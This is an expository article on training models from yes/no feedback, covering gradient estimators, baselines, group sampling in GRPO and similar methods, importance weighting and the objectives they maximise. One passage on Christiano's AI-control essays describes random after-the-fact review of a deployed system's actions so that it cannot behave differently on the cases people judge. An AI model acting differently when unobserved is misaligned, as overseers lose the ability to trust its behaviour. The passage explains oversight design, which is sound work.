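# Learning from yes/no feedback on a few sampled answers: gradient estimates, sample efficiency and the risk of rare outputs

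## Two ways to tell a model it was wrong

A machine-learning model that answers questions assigns a probability to every answer it could give. It outputs either the most probable answer or one drawn at random according to those probabilities. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine the probabilities, so that good answers become more likely. Each training step moves the parameters a short way along a gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how fast some measure of success would rise if that parameter rose a little.

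The gradient depends on what the trainers know about the right answer. In supervised learning, they supply a correct answer, called a label. With binary feedback, the model answers first and the trainers say only whether that answer is right. Learning theorists call this bandit feedback, after the slot machines whose players see only the payout of the arm they pulled. *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* (Erez, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sorting images into more than 10,000 categories, where a human rater sees an image and the model's guess and says only whether the guess is correct. Much of the recent progress of language models in mathematics and programming comes from this kind of training, usually with a program checking the answers instead of a person.

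### One question, two updates

Suppose a question has four options and B is correct. The model gives A a probability of 50%, B 10%, C 30% and D 10%, and it answers A. A teacher could respond "the answer is B" or "A is wrong". Both are true, but they change the model's probabilities in quite different ways.

Most classifiers, and language models at each word they write, get their probabilities from a function called softmax. The model computes a number $z_k$ for each option, its logit, and softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

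$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Supervised learning maximises the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Here that is $\log p_B = z_B - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating with respect to $z_k$, the first term contributes 1 if $k$ is B and 0 otherwise, and the second contributes $-p_k$. So

$$\frac{\partial \log p_B}{\partial z_k} = y_k - p_k$$

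where $y$ is the "one-hot" label, a list with a 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Logistic Regression* gives the same result for a simple linear classifier, with each entry multiplied by the input. Hasegawa-Johnson, in *Lecture 13*, spells out what the formula does there: one step shifts the weights of the labelled class towards the input and the weights of every other class away from it.

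For the four options, the gradient is (0, 1, 0, 0) − (0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1) = (−0.5, +0.9, −0.3, −0.1). All four logits move even though the model sampled only A, and the correct option, B, gets the largest push.

The simplest update for "A is wrong" reverses the sign of the step that the label "A" would have produced, which gives (−0.5, +0.1, +0.3, +0.1). The score-function estimator, the standard way to turn verdicts into gradients, gives the same step if a wrong answer gets a reward of −1. The table shows where each update leaves the model after one step of size 1.

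| Option | Before | Logit change, "the answer is B" | After | Logit change, "A is wrong" | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | −0.5 | 35.2% | −0.5 | 32.6% |
| B (correct) | 10% | +0.9 | 28.5% | +0.1 | 11.9% |
| C | 30% | −0.3 | 25.8% | +0.3 | 43.6% |
| D | 10% | −0.1 | 10.5% | +0.1 | 11.9% |

The label nearly triples the probability of B, while the verdict barely raises it and makes C, which is also wrong, the most probable answer. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) derive the general rule in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. After a "wrong" verdict, the logit of the sampled option falls and the others rise in proportion to the probabilities they already have. The most probable remaining option therefore gains most, as *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) also proves, whether or not it is right. This is a sensible way to spread the probability if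 the model's second choice tends to be good, but if it tends to be bad, as here, the model has to be wrong again before it makes progress.

In row D, the label lowers D's logit, but D's probability rises slightly because the logits of A and C fall more. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) describes supervised learning as implicitly pushing down wrong options, since the probabilities must sum to one and any gain for the correct option must come from its competitors. This is true of the competitors' combined probability, but not always of each competitor's.

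If the model had sampled B instead, the verdict "B is right" would have produced exactly the supervised update, because a "yes" on a question with one correct option amounts to a label. Binary feedback is weak because a "yes" is rare. The pass rate, the probability that one sampled answer is correct, is 10% here, so nine verdicts in ten are an uninformative "no".

### Why anyone uses the weaker signal

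One reason is that judging an answer can take less time and money than producing one. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report figures for both in *GDPval*, a benchmark OpenAI built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations. On 220 of its tasks, an expert needed on average 404 minutes to do the work (worth $361 at median wages) and 109 minutes to assess a finished piece (worth $86). *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates from these figures that reviewing took 27% as long as doing the work.

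So one demonstration takes about as long as 3.7 verdicts. On a four-option question, verdicts would be quicker, because three noes are enough to identify the right answer. But three noes rule out very little when the task is a legal brief or an engineering drawing, which has countless possible answers. The figures are also rough for this purpose, because the experts reported their own working times (though other experts checked them) and the graders ranked pieces of work against each other, which is not quite the same as giving a yes/no verdict. The rankings were also noisy, with two human graders agreeing 71% of the time.

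When a program can judge the answers, feedback takes almost no human work. A test suite can run a piece of code, and a script can compare the last line of a calculation with a stored result. Zhu and colleagues count the saving in human annotation among the method's main advantages.

A stored result is a label, of course, which makes it odd at first sight that anyone would reduce it to a yes or no. But it labels only the last line. A language model usually writes a long chain of reasoning before its final answer, and many different chains can end in the same place. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the probability of a final answer $y$ to a question $x$ as a sum over all the chains $z$ that lead to it:

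$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z:\, f(z) = y} m(z \mid x)$$

Here $m(z \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes chain $z$, and $f$ reads off the answer at its end. Supervised learning would follow the gradient of the logarithm of this sum, but there are far too many chains to add up, and a gradient cannot pass through the act of sampling one of them. Trainers can instead sample a few chains and check the answer each one reaches. According to the paper, reinforcement learning (training on rewards) is used in such cases "as a workaround to this non-differentiability", not because it offers a better objective. People could also write example chains of reasoning by hand and train the model on those, but that again means paying for demonstrations.

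Many questions also have more than one good answer. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, therefore define the pass rate over a set of correct answers. A checker can accept any answer in the set, but with a label, only one answer counts as correct and the rest count as mistakes.

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), stressed this last point in Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, an early essay about a system that answers questions in ordinary language. Training on human answers gives zero payoff to any answer unlike the human one, and it limits the system to the human way of answering. Such a system won't learn to use stiff, formulaic language where that is its clearest option, to outdo its reviewers on topics it finds easy, or to admit ignorance of common-sense facts that any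 person would know. Scoring the system's own answers removes these limits.

Christiano's main concern in the essay, though, is the expense of feedback. People can label a set of images once and train any number of models on it, but feedback is specific to the model that produced the answers. A new model needs new feedback, and the same model needs more as training changes its answers. Christiano thought this expense "a particularly hard constraint for AI control", because the approaches he found most promising relied on people repeatedly judging a system's behaviour. A grant summary in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016), published for the Future of Life Institute, includes the same worry that human control becomes "increasingly limiting and expensive" as AI grows more capable.

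To make limited human judgement go further, Christiano suggested that people judge only the most informative cases, or train a second model to predict their ratings and do most of the rating. A companion essay, Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, proposes that people judge a small random sample of a deployed system's actions, chosen after it has acted, so that the system cannot behave differently on the cases they will judge. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used a learned rater to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. The rater learned from people's comparisons of pairs of short clips, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment.

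Automatic checkers have since made verdicts plentiful in mathematics and programming. They have helped much less with work that only an expert can assess, where the 109-minute figure still applies.

### Three meanings of sample efficiency

Whether binary feedback is an efficient way to learn depends on what researchers count. Sample efficiency is the performance a method reaches per unit of data, and researchers use at least three units: questions, judged answers (each a sampled answer with its verdict), and computation, which includes both generating the answers and updating the model.

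In this example with invented numbers, three methods reach the same test accuracy. Generating an answer takes one unit of computation, as does each training pass on it. "Wide" samples many answers to each of a few questions. "Fresh" samples a few answers to each of many questions and trains on each answer once. "Reuse" also samples a few answers per question, but it uses fewer questions than "Fresh" and trains on each answer four times.

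| Method | Questions | Answers per question | Judged answers | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | **100** | 64 | 6,400 | 12,800 |
| Reuse | 600 | 5 | **3,000** | 15,000 |
| Fresh | 800 | 5 | 4,000 | **8,000** |

Each method is best on one measure and worst on another. Wide is the best choice for someone with few questions, Reuse for someone who pays experts for verdicts, and Fresh for someone with a free checker and high electricity costs.

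Real experiments show similar reversals. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared sampling 64 answers per question with sampling 5 on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Sampling 64 led to more learning per question, but sampling 5 led to more learning per unit of computation early in training, a gap that later closed. Graphs often plot progress against training steps, which can hide how many answers each method generates. *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026) reports that its method, POPO, and the established method DAPO both learn much faster per step than their rivals. But DAPO generates extra answers at each step, and POPO typically needs only 30% as many answers to reach comparable results.

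Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small language model on a single problem, either an algebra problem or one of a handful of others. With the best of these problems, the model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on a set of 1,209 problems gave the same score. But each training step sampled 1,024 answers to the one problem, and the runs lasted well over a thousand steps, so the model needed more than a million judged answers. Training on the larger set used the same number of answers per step, so using a single problem reduced the number of questions needed but not the number of verdicts. Part of the gain, from one problem or from many, came from the model learning to put its answers in the expected format.

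Papers rarely give enough figures to convert one unit into another. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) surveyed 80 methods for making this kind of training more efficient and found that, for 67 of them, papers reported only one kind of saving. For 50 methods they reported a speedup without showing whether the model learned more from its data, and for the other 17 they reported better learning without the time it took.

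The judged answer is the fairest unit for comparing yes/no feedback with supervised learning, because the teacher has to supply a verdict for each judged answer and a label for each supervised example. In the four-option example, it takes a handful of verdicts to replace one label, but it could take more if there are more possible answers, or fewer if the model is already good.

Yes/no feedback can only judge answers that the model has produced. Davis and Recht point out that if neither the model nor its engineers can generate correct answers, no refinement of the algorithm will get training started. The model in the example gives B one time in ten. In a laboratory, its trainers can wait for that to happen. A deployed model that learns from its users can get feedback on B only by giving some of them that unlikely answer, and on other questions the unlikely answer may be harmful.

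## Calculating a gradient from a few sampled answers

A label gives the gradient directly. With binary feedback, trainers have to estimate it from the answers the model happens to produce and the verdicts on them. What they want to raise is the pass rate. Let $\pi(a)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $a$, and let the reward $r(a)$ be 1 if $a$ is correct and 0 if it isn't. The pass rate is then

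$$p = \sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a)$$

Training changes the probabilities, but a wrong answer stays wrong, so the gradient of the pass rate is

$$\nabla p = \sum_a r(a)\, \nabla \pi(a)$$

This formula is no use as it stands, because it runs over every answer the model could give and the trainers have verdicts on only a few. A few samples can, however, estimate an average over the model's own answers. To turn the sum into such an average, each term needs a factor of $\pi(a)$, the frequency with which the model gives that answer. The factor comes from a standard identity of calculus:

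$$\nabla \log \pi(a) = \frac{\nabla \pi(a)}{\pi(a)}, \quad\text{so}\quad \nabla \pi(a) = \pi(a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a)$$

Writing $S(a)$ for $\nabla \log \pi(a)$, the score of answer $a$, and substituting gives

$$\nabla p = \sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a)\, S(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(a)\, S(a)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over answers sampled from the model. So the trainers sample an answer, obtain a verdict, and multiply the answer's score by its reward. They can compute the score without knowing the right answer, since it is simply the step that supervised learning would take if the sampled answer were the label. The result is unbiased, which means that its average over many samples is exactly $\nabla p$.

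Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for neural networks with random outputs and named the method REINFORCE. The proof covers only the average step, so it doesn't rule out a bad result in a particular run. Williams describes a learner choosing between two actions. Its average step always points towards the better action, but it has some chance of settling permanently on the worse one.

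### How noisy one verdict is

For a question with one correct answer, the estimate can take only two values. With probability $p$ the model gives the correct answer, and the estimate is that answer's score. Otherwise the reward is 0 and so is the estimate. In terms of the logits of a softmax, the score of the correct answer is $e^* - \pi$, where $e^*$ is the one-hot label and $\pi$ is the list of the model's probabilities. This is the gradient a label would have given. The mean of the estimate is therefore

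$$p\,(e^* - \pi)$$

The natural measure of noise is the total variance, the average squared distance between the estimate and its mean. The average squared length of the estimate is $p\,\|e^*-\pi\|^2$, and subtracting the squared length of the mean leaves

$$p\,\|e^*-\pi\|^2 - p^2\,\|e^*-\pi\|^2 = p(1-p)\,\|e^*-\pi\|^2$$

Dividing the squared signal by the noise gives a ratio that depends only on the pass rate:

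$$\frac{p^2\,\|e^*-\pi\|^2}{p(1-p)\,\|e^*-\pi\|^2} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the four-option example, where the pass rate is 10%, the label's gradient has a squared length of 1.16. The mean of the estimate is a tenth of that gradient, so its squared length is 0.0116. The estimate's total variance is 0.1044, nine times the squared length of its mean.

Averaging $N$ judged answers divides the variance by $N$, so reducing the noise to the size of the signal takes $(1-p)/p$ answers.

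| Pass rate | Signal over noise, one answer | Judged answers for a ratio of one | Chance that all of these are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 9 | 39% |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 99 | 37% |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 999 | 37% |

A single label gives $e^* - \pi$ exactly, whatever the pass rate. At a pass rate of 0.001, an estimate from 999 yes/no verdicts still has as much noise as signal. More than a third of the time, all 999 verdicts are "no" and the model doesn't change.

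The ratio $p/(1-p)$ holds for any model when the question has one correct answer, because the estimate is either zero or one fixed list of numbers. When a question has several correct answers, or several chains of reasoning that reach the same answer, their scores differ. This adds noise, so the ratio is then at most $p/(1-p)$.

Trainers don't need a ratio of one on every question because they usually average over many questions in each step, which reduces the noise as long as the questions' gradients point in similar directions. Supervised learning also has some noise from the choice of questions, but it doesn't have the noise that comes from sampling answers.

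### Subtracting a baseline

With rewards of 1 and 0, a "no" leaves the model as it was. The update for "A is wrong" in the four-option example used a reward of −1 instead and pushed A down. Both are legitimate, because the trainers can subtract any fixed number $b$, called a baseline, from every reward without changing the average of the estimate. The reason is that the average score is zero:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a) = \sum_a \nabla\pi(a) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

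The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward $r$ therefore leaves the average of $(r-b)\,S$ equal to $\nabla p$, as long as $b$ does not depend on the answer whose reward it is subtracted from. Using rewards of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 is equivalent to using a baseline of one half and doubling the step size.

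The baseline does change the noise. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, give the value that makes the noise smallest, a result from earlier work:

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[r\,\|S\|^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|S\|^2\right]}$$

This baseline is an average reward that gives more weight to answers with longer score vectors. In the four-option example it is 0.18, and it lowers the total variance from 0.1044 to 0.0834. A baseline equal to the pass rate, 0.1, lowers the variance nearly as much, to 0.0876. A baseline of one half raises it to 0.1484, so rewards of +1 and −1 are noisier here than rewards of 1 and 0. Even the best baseline only reduces the number of judged answers needed for a ratio of one from nine to a little over seven.

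With just two options, the best baseline, $1-p$, removes the noise completely. The model takes the same step whichever option it samples, which makes sense because a "no" to one option means the other is correct.

If right and wrong answers have scores of about the same length, the best baseline is the pass rate $p$. Subtracting it reduces the average squared length of the estimate by a fraction $p$, so by 90% for a question the model gets right nine times in ten, but by only 10% for one it gets right one time in ten. Baselines therefore help least on hard questions, where the noise is worst. Decugis and colleagues warn that the equal-length assumption often fails in language models, because their wrong answers tend to be longer.

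In practice, trainers don't know the pass rate and have to estimate it. Williams discusses using a running average of past rewards as the baseline, and reports that adaptive baselines like this can greatly speed up learning, although the theory gave no basis for choosing among them. A single running average is a poor estimate of each question's pass rate when some questions are easy and others hard.

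The leave-one-out baseline avoids this problem. The trainers sample $G$ answers to the same question and compare each answer's reward with the average reward of the other $G-1$:

$$b_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

The model generates the other answers independently, so $b_i$ does not depend on answer $i$ and the estimate stays unbiased. This baseline needs no extra samples, as Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) point out in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* They credit the formula to Mnih and Rezende (2016) in *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions by Sampling Without Replacement* (2020). Many training programs instead subtract the average reward of the whole group, including answer $i$. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that this only multiplies every step by $(G-1)/G$, which a slightly higher learning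 rate undoes.

### Two answers to the same question

With $G = 2$, each answer's baseline is the other answer's reward, and the estimate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(r_1-r_2)\,S_1 + (r_2-r_1)\,S_2\right] = \frac{(r_1-r_2)(S_1-S_2)}{2}$$

If both answers are right or both are wrong, $r_1 - r_2$ is zero and the model doesn't change. If only one is right, the step is in the direction of the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's score.

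Suppose the model in the four-option example samples A and B. Their scores are $e_A - \pi$ and $e_B - \pi$, so $\pi$ cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The step raises B's logit by one half, lowers A's by one half, and leaves C and D unchanged. The model samples one correct and one incorrect answer with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 18% here. The average step over all possible pairs is $p(e^*-\pi)$, the exact gradient.

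The leave-one-out baseline can increase noise when there are few answers. With two judged answers, it estimates the pass rate from only one other answer, which is a very rough guide. The total variance in this example is then 0.0784, compared with 0.0522 without a baseline. With eight answers, the baseline reduces the variance slightly, from 0.0131 to 0.0122. When all answers have scores of similar length and the noise is much larger than the signal, the baseline reduces noise only if $Gp$, the expected number of correct answers in the group, is greater than one. It therefore increases noise on hard questions with small groups.

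Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, write out the estimate for groups of any size. If $\hat p$ is the fraction of the group that is correct, it is

$$\frac{G}{G-1}\;\hat p\,(1-\hat p)\,\left(\bar S_{\text{right}} - \bar S_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

where the bars denote averages over the right and the wrong answers. With one right answer out of two, the factor in front is one half, as before. The factor $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is largest for an evenly split group and falls to zero when all the verdicts agree. GRPO, a widely used training method, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes what the training maximises.

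### Groups in which every verdict agrees

All $G$ answers are right with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the chance that a group produces no update is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate | No update, G = 2 | No update, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 82% | 43% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 98% | 92% |
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 99.8% | 99.2% |

At a pass rate of 0.01, 800 judged answers contain about eight correct ones, however the trainers group them. Dividing them into 400 pairs gives about 7.9 mixed groups on average, and dividing them into 100 groups of eight gives about 7.7. The number of useful groups hardly changes, but the share of wasted groups falls because there are fewer groups, which makes larger groups look far more efficient than they are. Larger groups do give a better average of the wrong answers to compare the right one with.

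Real collections of questions contain many that a model almost always or almost never gets right. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight answers would produce no update. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, sampled eight answers to each of 37,970 problems from a small language model before any training. On 51.4% of the problems, the eight answers were all right or all wrong.

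Many of these questions would still give no gradient with much larger groups. In *SPEED-RL*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each of 1,000 mathematics questions from two models. The smaller model got no correct answer on about 34% of the questions, and the larger on 25.8%. A model may still be able to solve a question it failed 50 times, since with a pass rate of 6% it would fail all 50 about one time in 22.

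When every answer in a group is wrong, the leave-one-out baseline prevents the model from learning from those mistakes. A fixed baseline above zero would still make the wrong answers less likely. Heckel and colleagues tested update rules that keep this effect. The rules helped when the model started with almost no correct answers, but made no notable difference when 30% or 40% of its answers were correct at the start.

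### Answers from another distribution

Everything so far assumes that the answers come from the current model, but often they don't. Generating answers takes a lot of compute, so trainers may take several training steps on the same batch, as the "Reuse" method in the earlier example did. After the first step, the model has changed and would no longer give those answers with the same probabilities. Trainers may also have only the verdicts that users gave on an older version's answers.

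Let $q(a)$ be the probability of answer $a$ under the model that produced it. The trainers can correct for the difference by multiplying each term by the importance weight $w(a) = \pi(a)/q(a)$. The $q$ then cancels in the average:

$$\sum_a q(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}\,r(a)\,S(a) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)\,S(a) = \nabla p$$

If the new model would give an answer twice as often as the old one did, that answer counts double. The correction works only if $q$ is above zero for every correct answer the trained model might give, because answers the old model never gave have no verdicts to reweight.

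The correction also costs precision when $q$ is small. Take a question with one correct answer, which has probability $p$ under the trained model and $q$ under the one that produced the data. The weighted estimate is $\frac{p}{q}(e^*-\pi)$ with probability $q$ and zero otherwise. Its mean is $p(e^*-\pi)$, as before, but its total variance is

$$p^2\left(\frac{1}{q}-1\right)\|e^*-\pi\|^2$$

The ratio of squared signal to noise is therefore $q/(1-q)$, which does not depend on the trained model's pass rate. The table shows the consequences for a trained model that favours the correct answer, giving it a probability of 0.5.

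| Probability of the correct answer under the old model | Its importance weight | Judged answers for a ratio of one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 999 |

In the last row, the correct answer appears only once in a thousand answers, so the data usually don't contain it, and when it does appear, the step has a weight of 500. The estimates are right on average, but almost none of them is close to that average. The variance of the weights is $\sum_a \pi(a)^2/q(a) - 1$, which grows without limit as $q(a)$ shrinks for any answer the trained model is likely to give. In the last row it is at least 249. Conversely, if the model that produces the answers gives the correct one more often than the trained model does, the estimate becomes less noisy.

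Long answers make the problem worse, because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for each word or word fragment in it. If the trained model gives each of 1,000 fragments a probability 1% higher than the old model did, the weight is about 21,000.

Trainers usually respond by limiting the weights, which reduces the noise but makes the estimate biased. PPO, which many laboratories have used to train language models on human preferences, ignores any further gain once the weight for a fragment moves outside a narrow band around one. If trainers generate new answers for every step, the weights stay at one and there is little to limit. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) found that the limit took effect less than 5% of the time on average in their experiments with PPO, and that removing it did no harm. Their models changed slowly from step to step, so the result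 doesn't carry over to verdicts on answers from a model that behaved very differently from the one being trained.

### From noise to learning time

Zhang and colleagues connect noise to progress through a standard inequality. Let $R$ be the ratio of squared signal to noise, and suppose that the gradient changes no faster than the parameters do. A step of size one then raises the pass rate on average by at least

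$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\nabla p\|^2\left(1-\frac{1}{R}\right)$$

At a ratio of one, the inequality guarantees no progress. Smaller steps help because the benefit of a step shrinks in proportion to its size, while the harm from noise shrinks with the square of its size. The best step size is $R/(1+R)$, which guarantees $R/(1+R)$ times the progress of a noise-free step. For one judged answer without a baseline, $R = p/(1-p)$, so $R/(1+R) = p$. At a pass rate of 0.001, it takes about a thousand small steps, each using one newly judged answer, to guarantee the progress of one step along the exact gradient of the pass rate.

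For the leave-one-out baseline, the same paper derives an upper bound on $R$ of $4Np(1-p)$ for $N \ge 3$ answers and pass rates $p$ below a quarter or above three quarters. Since September 2025, the preprint has carried a notice that its authors are investigating an issue with the paper. At low pass rates, though, the bound is consistent with the exact value for rewards without a baseline, $Np/(1-p)$, which is smaller.

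A guarantee gives only a lower limit on progress, but Werfel, Xie and Seung, in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, calculated the actual course of learning in a network simple enough to allow it. The network has $N$ inputs and $M$ outputs, and each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so there are $MN$ weights to learn. A second network with fixed weights supplies the target outputs. The error is half the sum of the squared differences between the outputs and the targets.

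The researchers compared three ways of learning from a stream of random inputs. Direct gradient descent uses the error of each output separately, as supervised learning does. In node perturbation, the learner adds a little random noise to each output and observes only how much the total error changes. If the error falls, the learner adjusts the weights to move the outputs in the direction of the noise, and if the error rises, it moves them the other way. Node perturbation is a version of REINFORCE. Weight perturbation works the same way but adds the noise to every weight. All three methods take the same step on average.

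At the learning rate that makes each method fastest, the error shrinks by a constant factor with every example. The table lists this factor for large networks. It also lists the number of examples needed to halve the error in a network with 20 inputs and 25 outputs, which is calculated from the full formulas.

| Method | What the learner observes | Error after each example, as a multiple of the error before | Examples to halve the error |
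|---|---|---|---|
| Direct gradient | The error of every output | $1 - 1/N$ | 15 |
| Node perturbation | One number | $1 - 1/(MN)$ | 410 |
| Weight perturbation | One number | $1 - 1/(MN^2)$ | 7,700 |

Learning from a single number is therefore slower by a factor of $M$, the number of outputs, when the noise is in the outputs, and by a factor of $MN$, the number of weights, when it is in the weights. Werfel and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the number of dimensions. A random change to $MN$ weights has one component along the gradient and $MN - 1$ perpendicular to it, so averaging out the others takes about $MN$ samples. Earlier work had estimated a slowdown of only the square root of the number of dimensions. The new formulas matched the average of 100 simulated runs in a network of the size used in the table.

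In the same calculation, the errors of all three methods fall at the same speed if they use the same very small learning rate, because the useless components then cancel out before they do any damage. But the direct method can safely take much larger steps than the other two, so it can learn faster. In a small network with an extra layer and nonlinear units, raising the learning rate tenfold made weight perturbation fail, and raising it tenfold again made node perturbation fail too, while direct gradient descent still worked.

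The learner in these calculations gets better feedback than a yes/no verdict, because it observes how much the error changed and can compare the same input with and without noise. But the inputs vary equally in every direction, which is a sort of worst case. If they vary mainly along a few directions, all three methods can learn faster and the gap between them can narrow.

The softmax calculation gives a similar slowdown for a model that guesses evenly among $K$ options. Its pass rate is $1/K$, and it needs $K - 1$ judged answers for a ratio of one. A language model can learn from verdicts despite having an astronomical number of possible answers, because it doesn't start from even guesses. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that earlier training has concentrated the model's probability on a few plausible continuations at each point. Using graded rewards from a learned rater, they varied a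 setting in PPO that trades noise for bias. The noisiest setting, which was also the unbiased one, earned the highest reward.

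## What the averaged update maximises

Suppose a model gives 16 answers to a question and one of them is right. A trainer can divide the right answer's score by 16, the number of answers, or by 1, the number of right answers. Both steps point the same way, but the second is 16 times as long. If eight of the 16 answers are right, the second step is only twice as long. Dividing by the number of right answers therefore gives relatively more weight to questions that the model rarely gets right.

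The two rules use the same verdicts but maximise different objectives. REINFORCE divides by the number of answers, which maximises the average pass rate. Dividing by the number of right answers instead maximises something close to the average logarithm of the pass rate, the objective that supervised learning maximises when each question has one correct answer.

### A function of the pass rate

Davis and Recht show that many common training methods maximise an objective of the form

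$$J_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h(p(x))\right]$$

where $p(x)$ is the pass rate on question $x$ and $h$ is an increasing function. The methods differ only in $h$. By the chain rule, one question contributes $h'(p)\,\nabla p$ to the gradient, so the derivative $h'(p)$ acts as a weight, $w(p)$, on improvements to that question's pass rate.

The proof covers any method that samples $G$ answers to a question and multiplies each answer's score by a number that depends only on that answer's verdict and on how many of the other $G-1$ answers are right. If $j$ of the others are right, let this number be $c_j$ for a right answer and $d_j$ for a wrong one. The model generates the other answers independently, so for a given $j$ both numbers are constants, and the answer's average contribution is

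$$c_j\,\nabla p + d_j\,\nabla(1-p) = (c_j - d_j)\,\nabla p$$

Averaging over the possible values of $j$, which follow a binomial distribution, gives the weight:

$$w(p) = \sum_{j=0}^{G-1} (c_j - d_j)\binom{G-1}{j}p^j(1-p)^{G-1-j}$$

For REINFORCE, $c_j$ is 1 and $d_j$ is 0, so the weight is 1 at every pass rate and $h(p) = p$. The leave-one-out baseline subtracts the same amount from $c_j$ and $d_j$, so their difference and the objective stay the same. Rejection sampling discards the wrong answers and averages the scores of the right ones, so $c_j$ is $G/(j+1)$ and $h$ approaches $\log p$ as the group grows.

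With a fixed group size, the objective never exactly equals $\log p$, because $w(p)$ is a polynomial and stays finite at $p = 0$, whereas the derivative of $\log p$ is $1/p$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0. Davis and Recht describe an alternative that samples until a set number of right answers has appeared, then averages their scores to give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $\log p$. But each right answer takes $1/p$ attempts on average, or 100 at a pass rate of 1%, and the sampling never ends if the model cannot answer the question at all.

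### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$, where $\hat p$ is the fraction of right answers. With 16 answers, the division doubles the step if eight are right (standard deviation 0.5) and roughly quadruples it if one is right (0.24).

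Designers usually justify such scaling as a way to reduce noise, but it also changes the objective. In a very large group, $\hat p$ is almost exactly $p$, so the weight is

$$w(p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad h(p) = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026) derive the same function in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*. They point out that statisticians use it to make the noise in a measured proportion roughly the same whatever the true proportion is. Whether this helps stabilise training is an open question, and Davis and Recht say they are not sure why the arcsine would be a good choice.

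With two or three answers, every group that contains both right and wrong answers has the same standard deviation, so dividing by it only changes the step size, and GRPO maximises the average pass rate, as REINFORCE does. With 16 answers, the general formula gives a weight of 3.7 at a pass rate of 1%, compared with 10 for an unlimited group. Programs also add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The larger this constant, the closer GRPO comes to maximising the average pass rate.

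GRPO's weight is also symmetric, so it is as high at a pass rate of 99% as at 1%, whereas the weight for $\log p$ falls steadily to 1 as the pass rate rises. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* conjectures that this extra weight on very easy questions makes a model's answers less varied when the training set contains many such questions.

### The series behind the log-likelihood

The same paper approaches the question from the other end, by starting with the log-likelihood and asking how much of it a few samples can recover. The logarithm has a standard series:

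$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Each power $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ sampled answers are all wrong. The first term of the log-likelihood is $-(1-p)$, or $p - 1$, which is the pass rate minus a constant. Maximising expected reward therefore means maximising only this term. The later terms matter most on hard questions, where many sampled answers may all be wrong.

Cutting the series after $T$ terms gives an objective somewhere between the two. The gradient of the $k$th term is $(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$, and adding up the first $T$ of these gives the weight

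$$w_T(p) = 1 + (1-p) + (1-p)^2 + \dots + (1-p)^{T-1} = \frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p}$$

The paper's method, MaxRL, estimates this gradient by averaging the scores of the right answers. Let $K$ be the number of right answers in a group of $G$. Then the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{G} r_i S_i$$

with no update if $K$ is zero. REINFORCE uses the same sum but divides it by $G$.

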